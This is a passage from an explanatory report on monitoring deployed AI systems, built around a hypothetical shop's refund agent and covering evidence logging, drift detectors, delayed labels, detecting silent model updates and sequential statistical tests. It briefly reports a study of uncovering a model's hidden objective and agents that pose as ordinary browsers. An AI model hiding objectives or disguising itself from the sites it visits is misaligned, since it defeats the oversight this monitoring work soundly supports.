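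But outside checks are often one-off events, as a workshop participant pointed out, and they depend on access. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams tried to identify a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. It can also be difficult for a website to monitor the agents that visit it. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, while 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

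### Tying evidence to its origin

Suppose reviewers find one violation in the first half of June and six in the second half. The supplier replaced the model on 15 June, and the shop rewrote the prompt on 18 June. To separate the effects of these changes, the shop needs to know which configuration produced each violation, so every record needs to include the model version, the prompt version, the policy in force and the time.

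A model's name may not identify exactly which version is running. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on whether they publish a log of changes to their models. It also covers whether they disclose *quantization*, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. A supplier that quantized a model without announcing it would be serving a slightly different model under the same name.

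Kasneci and Kasneci want the system to record, for every action, the evidence behind it, how uncertain the system was, and the rule that authorised it. The shop would store the order, the retrieved paragraph and the number of the refund rule with each payment. A reviewer could then quickly see that a paragraph on faulty goods doesn't cover a customer who changed her mind.

Traccia, a system from Naik and colleagues, turns traces into evidence for compliance. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open telemetry standard, so that records from different tools use the same names for the same things. It adds the results of automatic policy checks to each trace and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the content. It then groups the records into packages that correspond to articles of the EU's AI Act, including those on logging and human oversight.

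The hash lets an auditor detect later changes to the record. If someone changes "$80" to "$60" in a log entry, the recomputed hash won't match the original. This works only if the person who changes the entry can't also replace the original hash, so the shop could send each day's hashes to its auditor to keep. Even then, a hash doesn't show that the original entry was true or that the log contains every case. If the agent's phone calls never enter the log, every hash will still match.

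A record that corresponds to an article of law doesn't prove compliance with it. For example, a perfectly preserved log may be full of approvals that people gave without proper review. Naik and colleagues stress that recording what a system does doesn't enforce a policy on it. They work for Algen.AI, the company behind Traccia, so their claims about the product need independent confirmation.

### Who is able to see the evidence

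Even when records are complete and well kept, the people who need them may not be able to get them. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't always solve this, because the times and details of an agent's activity can be enough to identify its user.

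One compromise is to share summaries. Clio, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, looks for patterns across many conversations. Its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say it can't definitively establish what users intended. Such a summary could show that refund requests are becoming more common, but not whether the agent's answer to one particular customer broke the shop's policy.

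Some customers run AI systems on their own infrastructure, occasionally on networks with no outside connection. The supplier then receives no telemetry, so the customer has to do the monitoring. Conversely, when employees use AI services through personal accounts, their employer has no record of it.

Openly released *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, take this further, because anyone can download them and run the model anywhere. A workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". That is a serious problem for a developer who wants to know whether people misuse its model, but it can be an advantage for the shop. If the shop runs an open model on its own servers, it can keep the logs itself, and no supplier can replace the model without its knowledge.

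However, most organisations buy a product with several layers. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build agents from templates. The platform automatically selects an OpenAI model, which the business can't inspect. The business supplies the instructions and decides which actions need approval, so HubSpot can't foresee every use. OpenAI can observe more of its own ChatGPT Agent because it controls both the model and the product around it.

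Nearly all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If an update made one of these models slightly worse at counting days, thousands of shops might each issue two or three wrong refunds a month, too few for any one shop to notice. The model's supplier could see the pattern by combining the cases, but it wouldn't know which refunds were wrong unless the shops reported them.

### How much monitoring happens in practice

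The best figures come from US hospitals, which use *predictive AI* for tasks such as estimating which patients are likely to return after discharge. The American Hospital Association asks hospitals each year what share of these tools they have checked on their own patients' data. MedTech Dive reported that 1,696 hospitals in the 2023 survey used predictive models, and that 61% of them had evaluated the models for accuracy. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* also gives 61% for accuracy, and 44% for bias, but puts the number of hospitals at 2,425.

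The 2024 figures are higher, but they depend on how researchers count. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the US government's analysis, reports 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for evaluation or monitoring after deployment, according to Healthcare Dive. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports 70.7%, 56.9% and 58.1% for the same year.

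The most likely explanation is that the lower figures include only hospitals that checked most or all of their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses similar questions, also uses a "most or all" threshold. If that explains the gap, about one hospital in five monitors some of its predictive tools but not most of them. Even the lower figures may overstate how many hospitals monitor their tools, because hospitals report on themselves, and one that checked a tool once after installing it could truthfully say it had evaluated the tool after implementation.

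Newer tools are spreading faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%, and found that 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recordings of consultations. Among the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their records supplier, so many have the same divided view as the refund shop. The local evaluation figures for 2023 and 2024 cover only predictive AI and may not hold for generative tools. The interviews with radiologists suggest that the gap between using AI and monitoring it can be large. Ten participants weren't monitoring their AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

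For AI agents, the only evidence available is counts of what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents on 30 agents up to the end of 2025. They found that 10 agents give users a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach their limit. Of 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. The share was highest, at 66%, for business agents, which are the most similar to the refund agent. They found records of third-party testing for 3 agents. The researchers didn't test the products, and only 4 of the companies they contacted sent substantive comments, so some agents may have monitoring features that were never publicly described.

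Model developers also disclose little. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, and the average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use the models after release and with what effect. Their index now has seven indicators on monitoring after deployment, such as whether a company reports misuse incidents and whether it promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith.

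In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications and found that performance and drift receive far more attention, and have more mature tools, than matters such as fairness and privacy. When labels are missing, many monitors track changes in the system's inputs and outputs instead.

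## How is drift detected, and when does it matter?

A monitor without labels usually compares recent inputs with inputs from the time of approval. For the refund agent, this can show that customers are asking different questions, but not that the agent now answers the same questions differently or that the right answers have changed.

*Drift* is a change after approval in inputs, model, configuration, users or rules that may mean earlier evidence no longer applies. It is *harmful drift* if it worsens the monitored risk by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. Suppose the agent's violation rate was 0.8% at approval and the shop tolerates a rise of 0.2 percentage points. Drift that raises the rate to 1.9% is then harmful, while drift that raises it to 0.9% is not.

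### What can change

| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Do customers' requests look different? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A voucher campaign raises the share of bundle cases from 5% to 25% | Yes |
| Relation between input and right answer | As many customers as before say that a parcel arrived broken, but more of them are lying | No |
| Model | The supplier puts a new model behind the same name | No |
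| Prompts and tools | The order database switches to American dates, so the agent reads 4 March (3/4) as 3 April | No |
| Permissions | The shop raises the amount the agent may pay without approval from $100 to $200 | No |
| Users' habits | Customers copy a phrase that worked for others, or staff stop reading the refunds they approve | Only in the customers' case |
| The rule | The shop shortens the return period from 30 days to 14 | No |

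Five of the seven changes leave the requests as they were, at least at first, so a detector that monitors only the requests would miss them. Monitoring the agent's outputs as well would help detect some of them. For example, the share of refusals might change when the agent starts to misread dates. But if customers lie more often, or if nobody tells the agent about the new return period, the agent keeps paying as before and its outputs look normal.

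Statisticians call a change in the inputs *covariate shift* and a change in the relation between an input and its right answer *concept drift*. A shorter return period, for example, causes concept drift. A customer who asks to return an item on day 20 may send the same message as a customer did last month, but the right answer has changed from yes to no.

The shop can track its own changes without statistics by recording every new prompt, permission and policy with a date, and it can test the agent before each change goes live. It needs statistics to detect changes that nobody tells it about, which come mainly from customers and the model's supplier.

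### Comparing two periods

The usual tool is a *two-sample test*, which measures how much two sets of data differ and how easily chance could produce that difference. Suppose the shop compares the amounts that customers asked for at approval with the amounts they ask for now:

| Amount requested | At approval | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 40% | 30% |
| $25 to $50 | 30% | 30% |
| $50 to $100 | 20% | 25% |
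| Over $100 | 10% | 15% |

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS test) adds up the shares from the lowest amount upwards and looks for the largest gap between the two running totals. If F₁(x) is the share of requests for x dollars or less at approval, and F₂(x) is the same share now, the test statistic is

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Up to $25, the totals are 40% and 30%. Up to $50 they are 70% and 60%, and up to $100 they are 90% and 85%. The largest gap is 10 percentage points, so D is 0.10. (A real test would use the exact amounts instead of four bands.)

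Whether 0.10 counts as a change depends on the number of cases. With n cases in each period, chance produces a gap above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. For 200 cases this limit is 0.136, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. For 10,000 cases the limit is 0.019, so the same gap is very strong evidence of a change. But a gap of 0.02 would also be statistically significant, and the shop would have little reason to care about a change that small.

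The *population stability index* (PSI) measures the size of the difference instead. For each band, it takes the old share p and the new share q, and adds up

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

The lowest band contributes (0.30 − 0.40) × ln(0.30/0.40), or about 0.029. The second band contributes nothing because its share didn't change, and the other two contribute 0.011 and 0.020. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a common rule of thumb that a PSI above 0.2 counts as drift. The total here is 0.06, so the shop would take no action. The voucher campaign, which raised the share of bundles from 5% to 25%, gives a PSI of 0.37 and would set off an alarm.

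Neither number measures harm. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in operation.

### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

Before Christmas, the share of requests about toys might rise from 10% to 40%. The PSI is then 0.54, far above the usual alarm level. If the agent handles toy requests just as well as other requests, its violation rate stays the same.

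Suppose the agent misreads the policy on engraved goods and breaks the rules in 40% of those cases, compared with 0.4% of all others. Engraved goods make up 1% of cases at approval, so the overall violation rate is 0.8%. When their share rises to 3%, the violation rate doubles to 1.6% and the agent breaches the condition. The PSI for this change is 0.02, a tenth of the usual alarm level.

Large harmless changes also occur in real data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The patient data shifted over time, but the model's performance fell little or not at all. A hospital that withdrew the model because its inputs had changed would have lost a model that still worked.

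An alarm that sounds for every change can also hide a new problem. Solozobov, an independent researcher, trained a simple credit model on loans that the lender Lending Club made in 2008, then monitored its inputs and predictions up to 2018, using 1.37 million loans in total. The PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every year after 2008, more than twice his alarm level of 0.25. From 2012 on, all four of his monitors were in alarm every year and their combined score was at its maximum. When he added random noise to borrowers' incomes and two other inputs, the PSI of the model's predictions for 2013 rose from 1.03 to 1.21, but the combined score could not rise any further. This was a deliberately hard test, since a real lender would retrain its model more than once in ten years. Still, the shop would benefit from keeping the individual readings as well as a red or green light.

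Checking each category of case separately helps more than changing the PSI's alarm level. If the shop had counted violations among engraved goods at approval, it would have known that even a small rise in the share of engraved goods was dangerous. This works only for categories that someone thought to define and that have enough labelled cases.

### Predicting errors from the input

When labels are missing, a monitor needs a substitute for them to detect harm. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input. The second model only has to rank most high-error cases above most low-error ones, even if its predictions are inaccurate. This may be easier than the original task if the first model's mistakes cluster in certain kinds of cases.

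The method has four steps:

1. On labelled data, choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that the cases above it include many real errors and few false hits.
2. In live use, count the share of cases above the cut-off.
3. Subtract the share of false hits measured in step 1. What remains is a minimum estimate of the share of cases with real errors.
4. Raise an alarm if this estimate exceeds the level at approval by more than the tolerance, after allowing for chance.

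Amoukou and colleagues note that any score that rises with the error could replace the second model. The shop could try its automated judge. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 10,000 cases at approval, and reviewers find that 60 are violations and 240 are false hits. Some months later it flags 500. If 240 are still false hits, there are now 260 violations, more than four times as many as before. But if the increase comes only from the judge misreading the wording of a new voucher, 440 might be false hits, and the number of violations would still be 60.

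The method therefore assumes that false hits make up no larger a share of all cases than they did at approval. This assumption lets Amoukou and colleagues prove a limit on the rate of false alarms, but it held only about half the time in their experiments. When it failed, the share was often less than 1 percentage point above its level at approval. They consider that small, but 1 percentage point is the refund agent's entire permitted violation rate.

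An alarm of this kind is most useful as a prompt to read the flagged cases. The shop can check the assumption by having reviewers read and label 50 of the 500. They should find about 26 violations if the agent has got worse and about 6 if the judge has.

Most of the test data were tables. For house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health records, the researchers left part of one group out of the training data, so that the model would do badly on it, and then gradually brought the group back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

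A harder test used US census data. The researchers trained one model per state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to the other states and to later years. The method found only 48% of the harmful shifts, although only 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version found 1% of them. The test counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter. Even so, a month without alarms from this detector wouldn't be good evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

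Another problem, which these datasets didn't have, is that the shop has very few violations from which to learn what the refund agent's mistakes have in common. With 200 reviewed cases a month and a violation rate of 1%, it collects about 24 a year.

### Watching for disagreement between models

Disagreement between models can also substitute for labels. If several models that do equally well on familiar cases start giving different answers on new ones, at least one must be wrong, possibly the one in use.

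Nguyen and colleagues base their method, D3M, on this idea. They train a model whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case, and draw many alternative sets of answers from it. On data like the training data, they repeatedly take a small batch of cases and record how far the most contrary set of answers departs from the model's main answers. After deployment, the monitor does the same with each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the earlier batches. For example, it would raise an alarm if the most contrary set usually differed from the main answers in at most 3 of 50 cases and now differs in 9.

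D3M was tested on three datasets on which a model was known to perform worse: data on heart patients from different hospitals, photographs from a re-collected version of a standard image set, and microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm at different batch sizes.

| Test data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 25% | 69% |
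| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node slides | 89% | 93% | 99% |

These results are good for such small batches without labels, but they varied widely between runs. On batches of 50 heart patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a hospital that installed D3M once might get a detector much better or much worse than average. D3M raised few false alarms on the hospital records that shifted without harming the model's performance. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, the model's performance fell, and D3M detected the fall about as well as the best competing methods.

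Models can disagree about unfamiliar cases even when the one in use is right about all of them. If the shop starts to sell furniture, alternative models might differ over what counts as damage to a sofa while the agent decides every case correctly. Amoukou and colleagues tested Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, on health survey data. With large batches it detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected at most 74%, with no more than 4% false alarms. They had an interest in the result because they were testing their own method, and they didn't include D3M, which has a different design. Which kind of detector to choose depends partly on whether the shop would rather miss a failure or investigate a false alarm.

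D3M can also miss harmful shifts. If the model in use was poorly trained, the alternative models already disagree a lot on familiar cases and may disagree no more on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of detecting a harmful shift can then drop to about the false-alarm rate, however many new cases the monitor processes. They advise starting with a model that performs well on familiar data.

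Both studies tested models that give a single prediction per case. The refund agent holds a conversation and calls several tools, so the shop would first have to reduce each case to a single label, such as "pay" or "refuse", and would miss errors the label doesn't capture.

### Changes that no label-free method can detect

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer to an input stays the same. When the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, that assumption fails. All the alternative models learned the 30-day rule, so they wrongly agree that a customer on day 20 should get a refund. A model that predicts errors from the input has the same weakness, because a request on day 20 looks the same as it did when a refund was correct.

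Better statistics cannot solve this, because a monitor that sees only the inputs and a fixed model's outputs computes the same result whenever those stay the same, even if the right answers change. Solozobov reversed the recorded outcome of up to 25% of the loans in his data, and none of his monitors' readings changed. This was inevitable because none of the monitors uses the outcomes, and he presents the test as a check on his software.

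Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, show how such a failure appears on the usual charts. They used a survey of mental health among technology workers and a model that predicts who has sought treatment. The model's most important input was whether a person's condition interfered with their work. They built a simulation of the survey and weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, as if more and more people were trying to cope without professional help. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 78% to below 70%.

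KS tests on the most important inputs found nothing. A third kind of monitor used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each input's distribution with the original. It raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 measurements, including one where precision had barely changed. These were false alarms, because the simulation had not changed the inputs. With 22 inputs to check each time, at least one often looked unusual by chance. Someone could reasonably have learned to ignore this monitor, but they would still have missed the failure.

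Lafrance and his coauthors recommend running such simulations before release to learn which relationships the model depends on. Precision fell below their 70% minimum once the link had weakened by about a third (95% interval, 21% to 44%). Weakening the links for four other important inputs never brought precision below 70%.

The shop could do a simple version of this with arithmetic. If 10% of requests are about broken parcels and the agent accepts every claim, it reaches the 1% limit when 1 in 10 of those customers is lying, even if it makes no other mistakes. That is a good reason to inspect a random sample of returned "broken" goods every month.

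### When the labels arrive late

Labels can reveal concept drift only once they are available. Lafrance and colleagues also simulated a label-based detector that raises an alarm when precision falls more than 5 percentage points below its starting level. They assumed 300 cases a day, so each of the 20 steps lasted about 1.7 days.

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6, after about 10 days |
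| One week | Step 10, after about 17 days |
| One month | None within the 20 steps |
| One year | None within the 20 steps |

With labels delayed by one month, the detector could not raise an alarm before the simulation ended. The delay equals 18 steps, and the detector needed 6 steps even with instant labels, so in a longer run its first alarm would have come at step 24, after about 40 days. The simulation shows that the delay adds in full to the usual detection time, not that late labels are useless.

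Such a delay can still be expensive. If the warehouse takes three weeks to open returned boxes, the agent handles about 7,000 more cases before the shop sees the first evidence of a new kind of false claim. A reviewer who reads a random sample within two days can shorten the delay for mistakes visible in the file, but the shop can't confirm that a box is empty until someone opens it.

The first labels to arrive can also mislead. Honest customers may return their goods promptly, while the empty boxes arrive late or not at all. If the shop finds one week into July that 0.3% of June's claims were false, compared with 1.2% of May's, the lower figure doesn't show an improvement, because May's figure has had a month longer to rise. The shop should compare June's figure with what May's was one week into June.

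### Detecting a model update that nobody announced

The shop can detect a change of model by sending the same requests every day and checking whether the answers have changed. The main advantage of a fixed test set like this is that customers can't affect the result.

A single score on the shop's 500 test requests, the obvious measure of drift, would often fail to distinguish the old model from an update that doubled its violation rate. At a violation rate of 0.8%, the shop expects 4 violations per run. At twice that rate, it would expect 8, but the old model would also reach 8 or more by chance about 5% of the time.

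Comparing answers works better than counting wrong ones, particularly on borderline requests. Suppose a customer asks to return a jacket late in the evening of the last permitted day. The shop sends its agent this message 100 times, and the agent pays the refund in 70 runs. A week later it pays in only 50. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so something has probably changed. With 20 repeats, the same percentages would be 14 payments and then 10, which could easily be chance. The shop learns less from a clear-cut request, because both the old and the new model might pay every time.

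If the shop tests 50 borderline requests separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it should expect two or three alarms a day from a model that hasn't changed. It therefore needs one combined test, or a stricter threshold for each request.

A difference in the agent's answers could also come from the shop's own prompt or database. To check, the shop can send a second set of requests directly to the supplier's model, without the shop's prompt or tools. If those answers have shifted too, the cause is probably on the supplier's side. These requests should go through the same account as the live traffic and run at different times of day, because a supplier may serve both the old and new versions of a model during a gradual rollout.

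This kind of test detects whether the model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. The new model may phrase its refusals more politely while applying the policy exactly as before. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 0.8% to 1.9% among live cases, the shop would need about 1,700 labelled cases from before the update and as many from after it. At 200 reviews a month, collecting each set would take more than eight months. The daily test can detect a change within a day or two, and the shop can then rerun its full set of tests, add reviewers, and decide which of its earlier evidence still applies.

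The daily test can also miss an update that affects only requests unlike the fixed ones. If the new model is worse at long arguments or at messages in Spanish, and all the test requests are short and in English, the answers will look the same as before. The shop should add requests from recent live cases and keep enough of the old ones unchanged to allow a comparison.

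## When should an alarm sound, and how much clean operation supports a claim of safety?

Reviewers count the violations in a sample. To sound an alarm, the shop needs good evidence from that count that the agent breaks the rules in more than 1% of cases. To declare that the condition holds, it needs good evidence that the rate is 1% or less. These are separate tests, and a small sample often gives too little evidence to pass either.

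### Two tests and the gap between them

A random sample is compatible with a range of true violation rates, from a *lower confidence bound* to an *upper confidence bound*. If the true rate were at the one-sided 95% upper bound, only 5% of samples would have as few violations as this one, and if it were at the lower bound, only 5% would have as many.

The *alarm threshold* is the level of evidence of a breach at which the shop must warn someone. Commonly, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the violation rate exceeds the limit. The *acceptance threshold* is the highest violation rate the shop tolerates. The evidence supports the condition only if the upper bound is at or below that threshold. If neither test is met, the condition is unresolved.

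Suppose reviewers draw 100 cases at random and find no violations. The lower bound on the violation rate is zero, so no alarm sounds. But the upper bound is about 2.95%, nearly three times the limit. An agent that breaks the rules in 2% of cases would still produce 100 clean cases about 13% of the time, so the shop can't claim that the condition holds, even though it has no reason to stop the agent.

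The monthly sample of 200 can't support the condition either, even when it is perfectly clean:

| Violations in 200 cases | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% | Unresolved |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.1% | Unresolved |
| 5 | 0.99% | 5.2% | Unresolved, just short of an alarm |
| 6 | 1.3% | 5.8% | Alarm |

The shop's rule of acting on 5 violations is therefore slightly less strict than a 95% test, which would wait for 6.

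Srivastava requires an organisation to fix the acceptance threshold before the test. Otherwise a manager who sees an upper bound of 2.95% could set the threshold at 3% so that the system passes.

Showing that an agent complies can take years if its true violation rate is just below the limit. If the true rate is 0.8%, reviewers need about 14,000 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1%. At 200 cases a month, that takes almost six years. If the true rate is 0.5%, they need about 2,000 cases, which takes ten months. A shop that wants to prove compliance quickly therefore needs an agent with a violation rate well below the limit, or many more reviews each month.

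### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Any check can raise a false alarm because of an unlucky sample, so the risk grows with each check. If the violation rate is exactly 1%, the shop's rule of acting on 5 violations gives a false alarm about one month in twenty, or a 47% chance of at least one in a year. If the rate is 0.8%, the yearly chance is still about 25%.

Adding each new case to one growing sample and recalculating the ordinary 95% bound doesn't help. The bound fluctuates as cases come in, so checking after every case gives random variation more opportunities to trigger an alarm. If the agent is exactly at the limit and the checks go on forever, a false alarm is certain.

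*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows how repeated checking makes errors more likely, using simulated yes-or-no results whose true average was 60%. The researchers calculated an ordinary lower bound on that average that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. But when they checked it repeatedly as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

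Drift detectors have the same problem, and it is worse because they usually compare many columns of data. A detector that checks 14 columns once a day, with a 5% false-positive rate per comparison, should produce about 21 significant results in 30 days by chance alone.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms in a simulated month of monitoring. The simulation used a single dataset of US census income records with 14 columns. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, across five repetitions.

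| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index, alarm above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at 5% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The PSI did so badly because its alarm level doesn't change with sample size. With ten bands per column, chance differences alone produce an average PSI of roughly 0.18 in a batch of 50, just below the alarm level, and about 0.045 in a batch of 200. The refund shop handles about 330 cases a day, so a daily PSI of all cases would raise fairly few false alarms, but one for a category with 50 cases a day would be useless.

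Raising few false alarms doesn't by itself make a detector good. Another of Singh's detectors, maximum mean discrepancy, raised hardly any, but it also failed to detect the change when he shifted people's ages by up to 20 years.

Singh also tested the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. His tables show identical results with and without the correction for every detector and batch size, although he writes that it substantially reduced false alarms but missed more real drift. He gives no detection rates for the corrected versions. He also puts 0.05 divided by 14 at about 0.007, when it is 0.0036. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised far fewer alarms than 14 uncorrected comparisons a day should, so perhaps his software had already applied a correction in the "standard" runs. The PSI result doesn't depend on this, but the experiment provides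 no evidence of how the Bonferroni correction affects false alarms or missed drift.

### A test that allows constant checking

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that a company can check after every case without raising the risk of a false alarm. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as the shop's 0.2 percentage points.
2. Take labelled cases from before release and calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. This allows for the chance that the agent was already worse than it looked.
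3. In live use, label cases as they arrive and update a lower bound on the current error rate. This bound is *time-uniform*, which means that with high probability it is correct at every moment, however often anyone checks it.
4. Sound the alarm when the live lower bound exceeds the original upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can sound only when at least one of the bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if monitoring never ends.

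The test makes no assumption about how the data change. The researchers tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images distorted in several ways. They counted a rise in errors of more than 10 percentage points as harmful. Only shifted digits consistently set off the alarm, although they look less damaged to a person than blurred or scribbled-over ones.

The price is that the test needs true labels. They may arrive late or in batches, but without any, the live bound never moves.

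Step 2 can also set the shop's alarm level too high. Suppose its agent made 4 mistakes in the 500 test requests before release, a rate of 0.8%. The upper bound on the original rate is then about 2%, and adding the tolerance raises the alarm level to 2.2%. An agent whose error rate has risen to 1.9% would probably never trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit in place of the original error rate, which suits the shop better because its condition is a 1% limit regardless of the agent's test results.

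### Monitoring as a bet

Most recent tests that allow constant checking, known as *anytime-valid* tests, rest on an idea that *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains as gambling. A monitor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that all is well. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the monitor doesn't gain on average. It sounds the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α dollars, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is $20, because someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching that amount.

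For the refund agent, the monitor's wealth could double at each violation and shrink by about 1% at each clean case. At a violation rate of 1%, the gains and losses balance. At 2%, the wealth grows and reaches $20 after roughly 770 labelled cases, compared with about 120 at 5%.

Being able to check at any time makes the test slower. After 200 cases with 6 violations, a single ordinary test would have sounded the alarm, but the monitor has only about $9. It would need 8 violations in those 200 cases to sound the alarm. However, it can do so before the month is over, for example if 5 of the first 50 cases are violations.

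A test of the average since release also reacts more slowly the longer it runs. Suppose the agent runs at 0.8% for a year, while reviewers label 2,400 cases, and then worsens to 1.9%. Reviewers have to label another 530 cases, nearly three months' worth, before the expected average even reaches 1%. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and sound the alarm when any of the tests reaches its threshold. False alarms are then certain in the long run, but the shop can control how often they come. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic guarantee of at least 1/α cases on average before a false alarm. With α at 5%, that is only 20 cases. To guarantee an average of a full year, or 2,400 cases, the shop would have to set each test to sound the alarm only once its dollar had grown to $2,400.

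*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring language models as a search for the moment of change that trades off false alarms against *detection delay*, the time between the start of a failure and its discovery.

### Getting more from few labels

At 200 labels a month, collecting 770 labelled cases takes almost four months. To shorten such waits, much of the recent work tries to speed up detection without adding reviewers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guesses by another model. Suppose the shop's automated judge flags 3% of the cases that nobody read. Among the 200 that reviewers read, it flags 6, but the reviewers find only 2 violations. The judge therefore overstates the rate by 4 cases in 200, or 2 percentage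 points, and the corrected estimate is 1%. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, but the guarantee against false alarms still holds because reviewers measure the judge's errors on live cases. This is an advantage over methods without labels, which have to assume that the judge's errors haven't changed.

Another approach is to choose better times to label cases. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) notes that if a company labels every hundredth case, a failure that starts just after a label goes unseen for 99 cases. Cao proves that any rule that uses only earlier labels to decide when to request the next one has such a wait in the worst case. A rule that also uses the inputs can avoid the wait by requesting labels as soon as the inputs change.

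In this scheme, a change in the inputs never directly sets off the alarm, because changes of similar size can raise or lower a model's error rate. Cao applied a California model that predicts people's incomes to two other places whose populations differed from California's by similar amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The scheme can become expensive, because a harmless change may lead it to request nearly every label. Cao's paper is a preprint, and he states that he used language models to help develop the proofs.

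Other researchers have extended these tests to new settings. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that keep updating themselves in use. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies betting within a single task. A second model scores each step, and the alarm can stop the agent before it finishes. The paper also describes a less strict threshold, calibrated on past examples. This threshold catches more failures, but its false-alarm guarantee can fail if those examples were unrepresentative by chance.

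*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that anytime-valid methods suit continuous monitoring, but that nobody had yet used them to judge whether an organisation's governance evidence is sufficient.

### How many clean cases support the condition?

If the true violation rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at confidence c is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 1 − c:

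(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, so p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For 100 clean cases and 95% confidence, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean cases that a limit requires:

| Limit | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | Time at 200 reviews a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Less than a week |
| 1% | 299 | A month and a half |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 months |

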